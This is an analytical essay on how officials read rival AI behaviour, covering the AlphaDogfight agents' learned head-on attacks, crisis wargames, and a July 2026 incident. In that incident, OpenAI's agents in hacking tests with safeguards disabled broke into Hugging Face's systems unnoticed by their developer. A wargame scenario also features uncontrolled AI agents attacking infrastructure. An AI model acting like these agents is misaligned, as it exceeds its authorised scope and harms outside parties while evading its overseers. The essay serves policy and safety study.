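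Human anchoring is the remedy with the best evidence, but it needs many records of how the people concerned behave. Diplomacy has a large online collection of human games, all played under the same rules. Naval crises are rare and differ from one another, and a system anchored to its own navy's officers might learn habits that the rival's officers don't share. Such differences would also complicate any rule that military systems must behave in human-like ways. A state may not want a strong anchor anyway because, as Scharre argues, fighting differently from people could be a major advantage in war.

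Crisis managers can telephone one another to ask what a move means, which DORA's opponents couldn't do. But if an AI controls the forces, the official who answers may not know that its copies learned in self-play to treat a withdrawal followed by a slow return as an offer to keep the two sides apart.

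## Head-on gun attacks by an AI pilot

In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, mostly by firing its gun while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. A one-on-one dogfight is purely competitive, like chess, and the pilot knew his opponent was hostile. But the agent relied on a maneuver that human pilots know about, though they may not practice it, and aircraft also meet when nobody has decided to fight.

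### A dogfight without bullets

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a larger program that aims to increase pilots' trust in automated combat. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the arena they built for the trials at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory around JSBSim, an open-source flight software package. Eight teams entered agents that each flew a simulated F-16. The agents fought the laboratory's own agents and later one another, and the winner fought a human pilot.

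Lockheed Martin's team came second. Its members set out the rules of the simulation in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An agent could adjust its stick, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It knew the position, speed, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft without any error. It did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. The simulator fired no bullets, so aiming at the opponent was the same thing as shooting it. The damage per second was

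$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where d is the distance in feet. This is zero at 3,000 feet and rises to 1 at 500 feet, and anything closer than 500 feet did no damage. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. A collision is not among the endings that Pope and colleagues list.

### Five fights against "Banger"

The human pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Coffee or Die. He wore a virtual-reality headset with a display that the laboratory designed to give him the same information as the agent.

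His opponent was an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. In the first four fights, it quickly destroyed his aircraft at the merge, the point where two fighters meet and pass. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger had watched the agent's earlier fights and tried to evade it. In the fifth fight, he survived the first few passes by turning hard out of the two aircraft's shared plane of motion, but he still lost.

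The agent won all five fights, and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and DeMay and colleagues both give the score as 5–0. Scharre gives 15–0, which very probably counts shots. The commander of a Navy F/A-18 squadron, reviewing the contest in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, credited the agent with 15 valid uses of its gun over the five fights and Banger with none.

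Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, and some conditions favored the agent. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that the F-16 models were unclassified and that the agent could exploit its precise control because it had perfect information about both aircraft. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the broadcast, called the simulation "a far cry" from flying such maneuvers in a real F-16. Other conditions favored Banger. He felt none of the forces of a hard turn, although the last fight included a long turn at nine times the force of gravity. He once went home and took a nap after holding that force for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. According to DIGIT, the agent also had to stay within the forces a person could withstand and could not learn during the contest, while Banger could change his tactics.

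### The shot that pilots may not practice

A forward-quarter gun attack is a shot at an aircraft coming toward the shooter. The Navy commander explains that training rules prohibit it because aircraft pointing their guns at each other may collide. Most pilots therefore never acquire the habit, and he considers the shot unlikely to hit anyway. The pilot has about three seconds to judge the other aircraft's plane of motion, its range and how far ahead of it to aim, while trying to avoid a collision. The commander wrote that the agent "would not waste any brain cells on self-preservation".

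Mock credited the agent with a "superhuman aiming ability". According to Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, other pilots at the event noted that it practically played chicken with its opponents, which would break the rules in live training. The article adds that no such rules apply in a real fight.

Exact information helped the agent aim within narrow margins. The edge of the cone is one degree from its center, so at 3,000 feet the agent could aim about 52 feet to one side of the opponent and still do damage. At 500 feet, the margin was less than nine feet. In a three-second pass, the agent could correct its aim 150 times, each time using exact position data. A human pilot first has to see what the other aircraft is doing. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that this is the hardest part of a dogfight, and that pilots watch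 for tiny changes in the direction the opponent's wings are pulling.

The damage formula also rewarded the agent for turning away late. If the aircraft close at a steady speed and cross the gun zone in three seconds, the damage rate rises evenly from zero. One-ninth of the damage is then done in the first second, three-ninths in the second and five-ninths in the third. A pilot who breaks off a second early for fear of a collision misses the chance to do more than half of the damage.

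Ben Bell, who led Heron's machine-learning work, told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. If it saw a 51 percent chance of a kill on the way into a neutral merge, it would take it. Suppose that a pass always destroys one of the two aircraft, that a kill is worth 1, that losing one's own aircraft costs w and that breaking off is worth nothing. Then attacking is worthwhile when the probability p of winning satisfies

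$$p - w(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With w equal to 1, any chance above 50 percent is enough. A pilot on board might set w at 9, and would then need a 90 percent chance. Bell said Heron could make the agent value its own safety more, which in this calculation means raising w.

### Two agents that learned the same attack

Bell told Tech Monitor that Heron used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and built in no expert rules. The company created a "league" of agents with different rewards and network designs, and trained the final agent against 102 of them. DIGIT reports more than four billion simulations in total. This closely resembles self-play, since Heron made the opponents itself, but Bell described them as "totally unique" agents rather than copies.

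Lockheed's team used more human knowledge. Its agent had three policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Fighter pilots helped design the reward for one of the three, which tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two were shooters. Their rewards depended on where their own nose pointed, regardless of which side of the opponent they were on, so they learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The combined agent trained against scripted opponents, earlier versions of itself and imitations of its rivals. It also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from the front and side.

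Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 in the championship match. Bell said that the two often pointed their noses at each other and both did damage, and that Heron's agent won when Lockheed's was off by a degree.

As Scharre stresses, Heron's agent learned to attack head-on without being programmed to, but the simulator's scoring made the tactic a likely discovery. Two teams with quite different methods arrived at it. An observer who knew how the simulator scored damage and that it gave both agents perfect information could have guessed that head-on attacks would appear. Banger could see the purpose of the attacks just by watching the earlier fights, but he still could not stop them.

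### From the simulator to the X-62A

Lockheed's engineers used rewards to build a safety norm into their agent, but none of its policies lost points for getting close to the opponent in a head-on pass. All the policies lost points for flying too low, starting about 300 feet above the minimum altitude. One policy also lost points for getting too close to the opponent, but only when it was behind, because the engineers wanted to stop it from overshooting. The shooters had no such penalty.

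If an agent had to keep a minimum distance, it would probably learn to get behind its opponent, as human pilots do, even if head-on shots were still allowed. Under the AlphaDogfight formula, a head-on pass broken off at 2,000 feet would do only 16 percent as much damage as one that continued to 500 feet.

Live flight tests included head-on approaches. In 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified to be flown by software, against a crewed F-16. *The U.S. Air Force Is Mock Dogfighting AI Piloted F-16 Fighter Jets*, in The National Interest, reports that the agent began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and then flew nose-to-nose engagements. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at more than 1,200 miles per hour. The testers thus left the riskiest geometry until last, and the reported distance was four times as far as the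 near edge of the simulated gun zone.

Any AI agent training with crewed aircraft would also have to follow their safety conventions. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), anyone who sees a dangerous situation developing calls "knock it off", and every aircraft stops maneuvering and answers in turn. A pilot can stop a single engagement by rocking the wings. Crews who are jamming or faking radio messages may not use the safety calls as a trick. If the pilot of a crewed aircraft loses contact with a remotely piloted one, the pilot has to assume that the link has failed and move farther away. These conventions work only if both aircraft belong to forces that follow the same manual.

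*Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) calls the X-62A the state of the art but notes that it leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The paper says the United States plans to deliver more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets with more autonomy than any earlier high-performance fighter, and that testing their software on the X-62A would take too much time and money. It offers a reinforcement learning simulator as a quicker way to find out what such agents can and cannot do.

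Chinese military researchers have also claimed that an AI beat a person in a real dogfight. According to FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, both aircraft were small and uncrewed, and the human flew his from the ground.

An AI pilot need not be a product of self-play, and the public descriptions support different conclusions about each system.

| System | Where it flew | What is known about its training |
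|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins laboratory's best agent | Simulator | Self-play, without human input |
| Heron's agent | Simulator | Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents |
| Lockheed's agent | Simulator | Reinforcement learning with pilot advice, scripted opponents and self-play |
| X-62A's agent | Real F-16 | Learned in stages; self-play not established |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Planned fleet | Reinforcement learning proposed for research; method in the aircraft not established |
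| Chinese drone | Small real aircraft | Self-play not established |

Pope and colleagues report that the other AlphaDogfight entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. So a pilot who sees an uncrewed jet behave strangely can't assume that a learned policy is flying it.

### A closing aircraft near a disputed border

In this hypothetical encounter, a crewed fighter is patrolling its own side of a disputed border when a rival's uncrewed jet turns and closes head-on, keeping its nose pointed at the cockpit. The jet's operators have authorized it only to shadow other aircraft and have locked its gun. But its AI controller trained in a simulator like AlphaDogfight's, where aiming counted as shooting, so it learned to keep its nose on the opponent, and locking the gun doesn't change that habit.

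The pilot in the crewed fighter could interpret the AI jet's head-on approach as a gun attack, an attempt to ram in which the rival would lose no pilot, or the result of a fault such as a stuck control. The jet could also be doing what its training rewarded, without anyone intending an attack.

The US military's standing rules of engagement allow a pilot to use force in self-defense against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They define hostile intent essentially as the threat of an imminent use of force, which the pilot should judge from everything known at the time. If time and circumstances permit, the pilot should warn the other side and give it a chance to stop. The rules don't specify a number of seconds, and the time available depends on the closing speed.

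The table starts at five nautical miles, the distance below which the Air Force manual counts an aircraft as within visual range, and uses AlphaDogfight's gun zone. The slower closing speed is implied by the Navy commander's figure of three seconds. The faster one is the speed reported for the X-62A's tests, assuming that was the rate at which the aircraft approached each other.

| Part of the approach | Closing at about 570 mph | Closing at 1,200 mph |
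|---|---|---|
| Five nautical miles to 3,000 feet | 33 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 3,000 to 500 feet | 3 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 500 feet to collision | 0.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

A radio warning would have to come during the stage shown in the first row. By the second row, the pilot is already within gun range and has hardly any time to ask anyone else.

The pilot's conclusion depends on whether he or she knows about the habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the approach the pilot thinks there is a 97 percent chance that the jet is only shadowing. A pilot who knows how people shadow may expect a shadowing aircraft to approach nose-on in one encounter in 1,000, while a pilot who has studied this controller may expect it in one in five. The other likelihoods are the same for both pilots.

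| Explanation | Chance before | Chance of this approach if true | Conclusion of pilot who judges by human habits | Conclusion of pilot who knows the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | 97% | 0.1% or 20% | 13% | 97% |
| Gun attack | 1% | 50% | 69% | 2.5% |
| Ramming | 0.5% | 20% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Fault | 1.5% | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |

The two pilots saw the same thing and started with the same view of the rival, but the first puts the chance of a gun attack or a ramming at 83 percent and the second at about 3 percent. The second pilot's knowledge would have to come from intelligence or from many earlier encounters. If the rival retrained the controller, the one-in-five figure could be out of date by the next patrol.

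Even the second pilot might not feel safe. A 3 percent chance of being shot or rammed in the next few seconds is a lot for a routine patrol, and the pilot can't see that the gun is locked. The rules make part of the problem easier because the pilot has to judge whether force is imminent, not whether the state, the operators or the policy is behind it. An armed jet that is about to fire is a threat even if nobody ordered it to fire, so the state's peaceful aim does little to help the pilot unless the state also controls the gun.

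The pilot can test for a stuck control by turning. If the other jet flies straight on, a stuck control becomes more likely. If it follows, a simple stuck control is unlikely, but an attack, a ramming and a learned habit would still look much the same until the last second.

Turning is also reasonable under all four explanations, much as Lee Sedol could look for a reply to move 37 that would work whatever AlphaGo meant by it. Banger's hard turn out of the plane of the fight spoiled the agent's first few shots. He then had to keep fighting until one side lost, whereas a pilot near a border may be able to leave. But turning away from a real attacker can let it get behind, where a gun attack is easier. The pilot may also give up airspace the patrol was there to hold, and a rival that noticed this could send such jets on purpose.

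If the pilot shoots the jet down, the rival's engineers may be able to show afterward that the controller had no order to attack. They would probably rerun it from the recorded flight data, but the result could depend on the hardware. Lockheed's team found that the same agent in the same scenario sometimes won on one type of graphics processor and lost on another, because differences of about one part in a million grew as the simulator updated 50 times a second. The team dealt with this by rounding the numbers that its policies received and produced. Without such a precaution, an honest replay on different hardware might wrongly show the jet turning away.

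## Wargames in which people had to read an opponent's AI

The encounter at the border was hypothetical, and officials can't wait for a real one to learn how they would judge it, so researchers put people with government or military experience into fictional crises and record what they decide. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish wargames that train their players from wargames that try to answer a question. Analysts may use the second kind to explore a new problem, or run the same game many times and draw inferences from the results. Either way, the method is meant for situations with little real-world data, such as officials trying to read a rival's AI. Four research programs have staged crises that bear on that problem.

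### Autonomy settings as signals

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors, draws lessons from a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. During the conflict, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment.

The reasoning resembles that of a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver knows there will be no swerving. Keating (2026), in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes how the political scientist Michael Horowitz reimagined the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his version, President Kennedy could have blockaded Cuba with a system that fired on any Soviet ship trying to get through, without waiting for his order. Horowitz also wrote that few things matter more to militaries in a crisis than awareness and control over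 decisions, which is a reason not to hand those decisions to a machine. More recently, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026), in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, discussed how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible.

A rival can see a steering wheel lying on the road, but can't tell by looking whether a patrol boat is under manual control or set to fire by itself. The rival may have to rely on what the owner says. In Jervis's terms the owner's announcement is a signal, which a bluffing owner can make as easily as an honest one.

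An honest owner has a different problem, because the setting changes what the system does as well as what the rival believes. In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which can happen without a malfunction. Keating cites an example from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent in minutes and recovered within the hour because trading programs were responding to one another. Two autonomous fleets could react to each other in a similar way, and a crisis manager may see what looks like a plan in the result, although no person chose most of the steps. RAND's finding comes from one game, so it shows that players can escalate in this way but not how often they would.

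Wong and her co-authors also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits the earlier argument that a ring of crewed ships is stronger evidence of resolve than a ring of uncrewed boats. They added that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not make a state look less committed.

Their best-known warning is about how machines read people. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals of de-escalation. They list this among the implications of their work, not the insights from the game, so it is a judgment that the players didn't test. James Johnson, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear strategy, gave Keating one reason to believe it. An AI built around fixed goals may miss a chance to de-escalate even when it is working properly, because nobody designed it for the ambiguity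 that rivals use to build trust.

De-escalation is also hard to detect because it often consists of something not happening, such as a radar staying off or nobody returning fire. A person who knows that the other captain could have fired may see restraint, but a system built to detect threats may register nothing. People could then misread the machines in turn. For example, an official might withdraw a ship as an offer, and the rival's automated controller might move into the gap. The official might then conclude that the rival had refused, though nobody on the other side had considered the offer.

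### What players knew about the rival's AI

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested whether knowing more about a rival's AI helps people avoid misreading it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players in total, each with at least ten years of experience in national security.

The players acted as Green, a nuclear-armed state whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Green's nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers invented the countries so that opinions about real ones would interfere less. They randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both groups the same crisis, military balance and goals. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI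 but not how it fitted into Purple's decisions.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which ran from mild to severe in four categories: diplomatic, informational, military and economic. In the later rounds, the players chose military responses and said which part of Purple's military network they wanted to hit.

| Round | What Purple did | How the two groups compared |
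|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caused a crisis with Orange | No significant difference in the kinds of response or in their overall severity |
| 2 | Struck an Orange airfield and naval base, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | No significant difference in targets or in the nuclear risk they expected |
| 3 | Struck widely in Orange and Green, including Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields | No significant difference in expected nuclear risk, but significantly more aggressive responses from the players who did not know Purple's AI |

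In the third round, the players who knew Purple's AI favored limited strikes and talked about leaving a way out for the rival's leaders and its algorithms. The others argued for "escalating to de-escalate", with a harder conventional blow to make up for what they didn't know and end the crisis sooner, but they stayed below the nuclear threshold. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once two states are already fighting.

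The third-round result is plausible but may be due to chance. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, one of which was statistically significant. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result more than a quarter of the time.

The five comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence too. With n players in each group, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference, measured in standard deviations, is at least about

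$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 14 or 15 players per group, d comes to about 1, a difference that would put roughly 84 percent of one group above the other group's average. If knowledge of the rival's AI had a moderate effect on players in every round, the game would probably have missed it. Players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have swayed several choices that the test treats as separate. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States, but it still writes that its findings run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The data don't support much confidence for or against that view.

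In the first round, players who knew what Purple's AI could do chose the mildest kind of signal, mostly diplomacy and intelligence work, ten times, compared with four times in the other group. They thought the AI would pick up weak signals, which RAND's team had expected machines to do badly. Players who didn't know what the AI could do preferred a middling level of signal, to test Purple's abilities, and chose it 23 times, compared with 14 in the first group. The game couldn't settle whether an AI would pick up weak signals, because CSIS had decided beforehand that Purple would escalate in every round, whatever the players signaled.

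CSIS also scripted Purple as hostile, so players who read it that way were correct. In the first round, the players who knew about Purple's AI disagreed about whether Purple's actions were hostile. By the third, everyone called Purple hostile. The game therefore shows how experienced people respond to an aggressor when they do or don't know about its AI, but it can't show how often they would mistake a peaceful state for an aggressor.

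In the discussions CSIS summarizes, both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, and both saw that Purple might misunderstand it. Players who knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning systems could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. But they expected such systems to work with probabilities, and CSIS adds that a system trained on past surveillance deployments would assign war a low probability, because wars are rare and extra surveillance is common. That reasoning is sound for a system that learned from history, but not for a controller that learned by self-play in a combat simulator, where nearly every encounter ends in a fight and nothing in the training would make war a rare event.

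In the second round, players who knew Purple's AI discussed attacking or deceiving the systems that helped Purple's leaders decide. This could slow the crisis and give people time to think. They were wary of hitting data centers, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. The other group preferred to destroy weapons, since it couldn't judge how Purple made decisions and a strike would at least be visible. Some in that group pointed out that cutting Purple's communications could make a bad algorithm worse by leaving it with outdated information. Blinding a rival's system would also make its next move harder to interpret, because an observer could no longer assume that the system was reacting to the actual situation.

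### A defense that fires by mistake

Players in the CSIS game either never saw Purple's AI make a mistake or didn't know they had seen one. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University built a game around an AI's mistake. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas ran it between August 2023 and November 2024 with people from government, the military, industry and academia (*AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*).

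*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a wargame played by 107 of these experts in 21 teams, and compares them with language models. The teams played senior US officials in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Small vessels of China's maritime militia were maneuvering dangerously around an American carrier group and had fired light weapons at a Navy helicopter without hurting anyone. The commanders said their crewed defenses could not keep up. A new AI-enabled weapon could, and the teams had to recommend rules for its use. The President had told them to protect American lives first, the carrier group second, and only then to avoid escalating the crisis.

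Whatever a team had recommended in the first move, it learned in the second that the President had used the weapon and that the weapon had killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers told the teams that the weapon had not performed as intended and asked them how to respond to China, which was trying either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

The researchers also randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. China's posture had a significant effect on the teams' decisions, but crew training did not. Accuracy seemed to matter a little, though its effect was not statistically significant. With eight combinations of accuracy, training and posture, there were fewer than three teams per combination, so the researchers could detect only large effects of any one factor and could learn almost nothing about how the factors worked together.

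China's posture may have mattered most because it was the only thing left for the teams to judge. The weapon was theirs, and they knew the killing was an accident. China had to decide whether the shots were an attack, and the researchers made that decision for China. To test how people read an opponent's AI, the game would have needed players in China's position. It is a good test of how officials try to contain what they know is an accident.

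A later version put the players on China's side. Keating played it in Washington in the fall of 2025 with a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists. They acted as the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which oversees the armed forces. The naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub, 95 percent accurate in tests, to coordinate the defenses of all Chinese ships in the area. Keating's team agreed, but only in a mode that required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US soldiers. American politicians called for payback, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Washington was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

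All the groups in Keating's session insisted on the mode with a human in the loop, despite assurances that the system was reliable, and they stayed in it however dangerous the crisis became. Their caution is one of the clearest results of the series. But the players were Americans imagining themselves as Chinese commanders, so their choices are weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would do.

The choice also had a consequence that wasn't explored in the script. If a state has announced that a person approves every shot, and one of its ships then fires, the obvious conclusion is that a person approved it. The announcement, which was meant to reassure the rival, makes the true explanation, a malfunction, harder to believe. A state that had openly left its defenses on automatic could more easily plead malfunction, but would bear more blame for having left them that way.

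### Judging a machine's accident

A rival that believes the shots were an accident may still want to retaliate. The Just Security commentary's claim that experts forgive human errors more readily than AI errors very probably comes from Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*. In their two survey experiments, US national security experts thought retaliation was more justified after an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops than after one that involved only human operators.

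The study and the commentary agree on the main point, but the study's abstract describes dead American troops and mentions neither the downed aircraft in Just Security's example nor the wish to punish the rival. The abstract gives the direction of the difference in experts' judgments, but not its size or the number of respondents. The finding can therefore support the claim that experts judge the two kinds of accident differently, but not that the difference would decide a crisis.

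There is a reasonable case for judging a controller's mistaken shot differently from a tired sailor's, because every ship in the fleet may be running the same software and the next encounter could end the same way. A government might retaliate, or threaten to, in order to force the rival to switch the system off. Others would say that the deaths are the same in both cases, that neither state wanted the incident, and that retaliating only adds a deliberate act to an accident.

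States don't always readily excuse human accidents either. Keating recalls that American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, when relations were comparatively friendly, and that the bombing caused a diplomatic crisis. The survey only compares two kinds of accident, so it doesn't show that experts would excuse a human one.

Respondents in these experiments knew the event was an accident, whereas a crisis manager would usually have to weigh that possibility against an attack. For human-operated weapons, a growing belief in an accident should considerably lower the pressure to retaliate. If Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg are right, the same belief would lower it less for an AI-enabled weapon. Interpreting an AI's behavior as erratic would then offer less protection against escalation than it seems to.

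They also found an effect in the opposite direction, with the experts less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. If an official's own software labeled a rival's maneuver an attack, the official might hesitate, which would help if the software was wrong but delay the response if it was right.

### An attack that nobody could attribute

In the Hoover games, everyone knew whose weapon had fired. In a 2025 RAND exercise, the players couldn't tell who was responsible for a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour scenario, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President. The cyberattack had turned autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against their users. It had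 killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world.

Fifty people took part across the four runs, and 17 of them were current or former government officials. All 11 people in the fourth run came from government, while 9 of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. Despite these differences, every group discussed who had most likely launched the attack and found that its response depended on the answer.

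If China was behind it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted without anyone controlling it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. Preparing to fight China was incompatible with asking for its closest cooperation, so a wrong guess would do harm as well as waste effort.

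The table below shows the participants' problem, with invented scores from −10 for a terrible outcome to 10 for an excellent one.

| Response | China did it | Terrorists did it | Uncontrolled AI did it | Average if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against China | 8 | −10 | −10 | −4 |
| Build a coalition that includes China | −6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Lock down networks together with China | −8 | 2 | 8 | 0.7 |
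| Take only steps that help in every case | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The modest response in the bottom row has the best expected score when officials have no idea who is responsible. With these scores, mobilizing against China is better only if they are more than 72 percent sure that China is responsible. If they could find out for certain before acting, they could always pick a response worth 8, which explains why participants in all four runs wanted faster attribution.

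Participants looked for responses like those in the table's bottom row, which they called no-regret options. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attack might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. An attack that is hard to attribute is most dangerous when officials expect more to follow, because each further attack they expect lowers the value of the bottom row, and so lowers the certainty they need before acting on a guess.

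A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. Nobody knew what the agents wanted, and the agents didn't communicate. Participants asked for an analysis of the agents' motives and "psychology" and for a quick way to capture and study a copy of the AI, perhaps with help from the companies that build such models. They also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, and a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency.

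Of all the games, this one came closest to asking people for the purpose of an AI's behavior, and the participants mostly answered by listing what they would need in order to find out. That is a legitimate result, because Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to discover which questions and tools matter, but it doesn't measure how well officials can read an AI's behavior. Nobody scored the participants' guesses about the culprit, and the facilitators gave them the answer between the two turns. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly from run to run and worked from notes of the discussions, so the four runs aren't a controlled comparison.

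RAND's European branch has since used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

### No game had a self-play opponent

None of these games appears to have included an AI that had learned by self-play. The CSIS players read about Purple's AI in an intelligence estimate, the Hoover teams read about the weapon in a briefing, and the AI agents in the Los Angeles scenario were part of a script. RAND's account of the 2020 game mentions autonomous settings and fast systems but no trained policy.

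People scripted everything the machines did in these games, and they chose acts that any officer would recognize, such as missile strikes and shots at a ship. The players had to deal with an unknown capability, an admitted malfunction or an unknown culprit, but nobody had to interpret a maneuver like move 37 or the ring of boats. The games therefore give evidence of how people respond once they have judged an act hostile or erratic, and of how much they want information that would help them decide which it is. The games did not test whether people would choose correctly between those two explanations and a third that hadn't occurred to them.

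Some of the games' limits are inherent to wargaming. The players in all four programs knew that nobody would die, and Keating's team made its decisions over coffee and bagels. A person who calmly insists on human control in a conference room might not do so with missiles on the way. More runs would help with the small samples but wouldn't fix this problem. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) replaced the players with AI systems in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, which makes it easier to run a game many times. But Panda and Reddie argue that games played by language models provide data about language models and not about people.

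Researchers could avoid other omissions. To test whether people read a maneuver correctly, a game needs a correct answer to compare with their reading, which a two-sided game could provide. Researchers could give one team an aim and let it write orders for simulated boats run by a controller that had actually learned by self-play. The opposing team would see only the boats. After each maneuver, it would write down how likely it thought an attack, a malfunction and any other purpose were, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the first team's aim and orders. They could also let half of the opposing teams watch recordings of the controller beforehand, to test whether familiarity helps as much as it did for the second pilot in the border example, which used invented numbers.

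Finding players would be the hardest part, because a maneuver can surprise the same person only once. Researchers could reuse a small group of experts by training several controllers from different random starts. When DeepMind trained AlphaZero's networks that way, they played differently from one another, so a player who had got used to one controller might still be surprised by the next.

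## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no equivalent of the facilitators in RAND's Los Angeles exercise, who told the players between turns who had carried out the attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this until a week after the intrusion ended.

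OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates. The agents were taking part in tests of their hacking ability, which OpenAI had restarted on July 7 after an outage. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly on July 21. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their joint *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

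### What Hugging Face concluded from its logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The language models that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts flagged the break-in, and the company then had other AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. These agents found many thousands of actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), more than a few people could plausibly have performed by hand over a weekend.

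Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It considered both a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, and said that no usage policy bound the attacker in either case. It named no operator or motive and reported the incident to the police.

Most of this was right. The agents were autonomous, and leaving the motive blank was better than guessing. But neither account of the model was correct, because a developer was running its own models with some safeguards deliberately switched off. In terms of Bayes' rule, the true explanation was not among the hypotheses considered. Hugging Face did have a clue, since it noticed that the agents' software seemed to be built on a security research tool. That fits a test gone wrong, but it also fits a criminal using a researcher's tool, and criminals break into companies far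 more often than laboratories do by accident.

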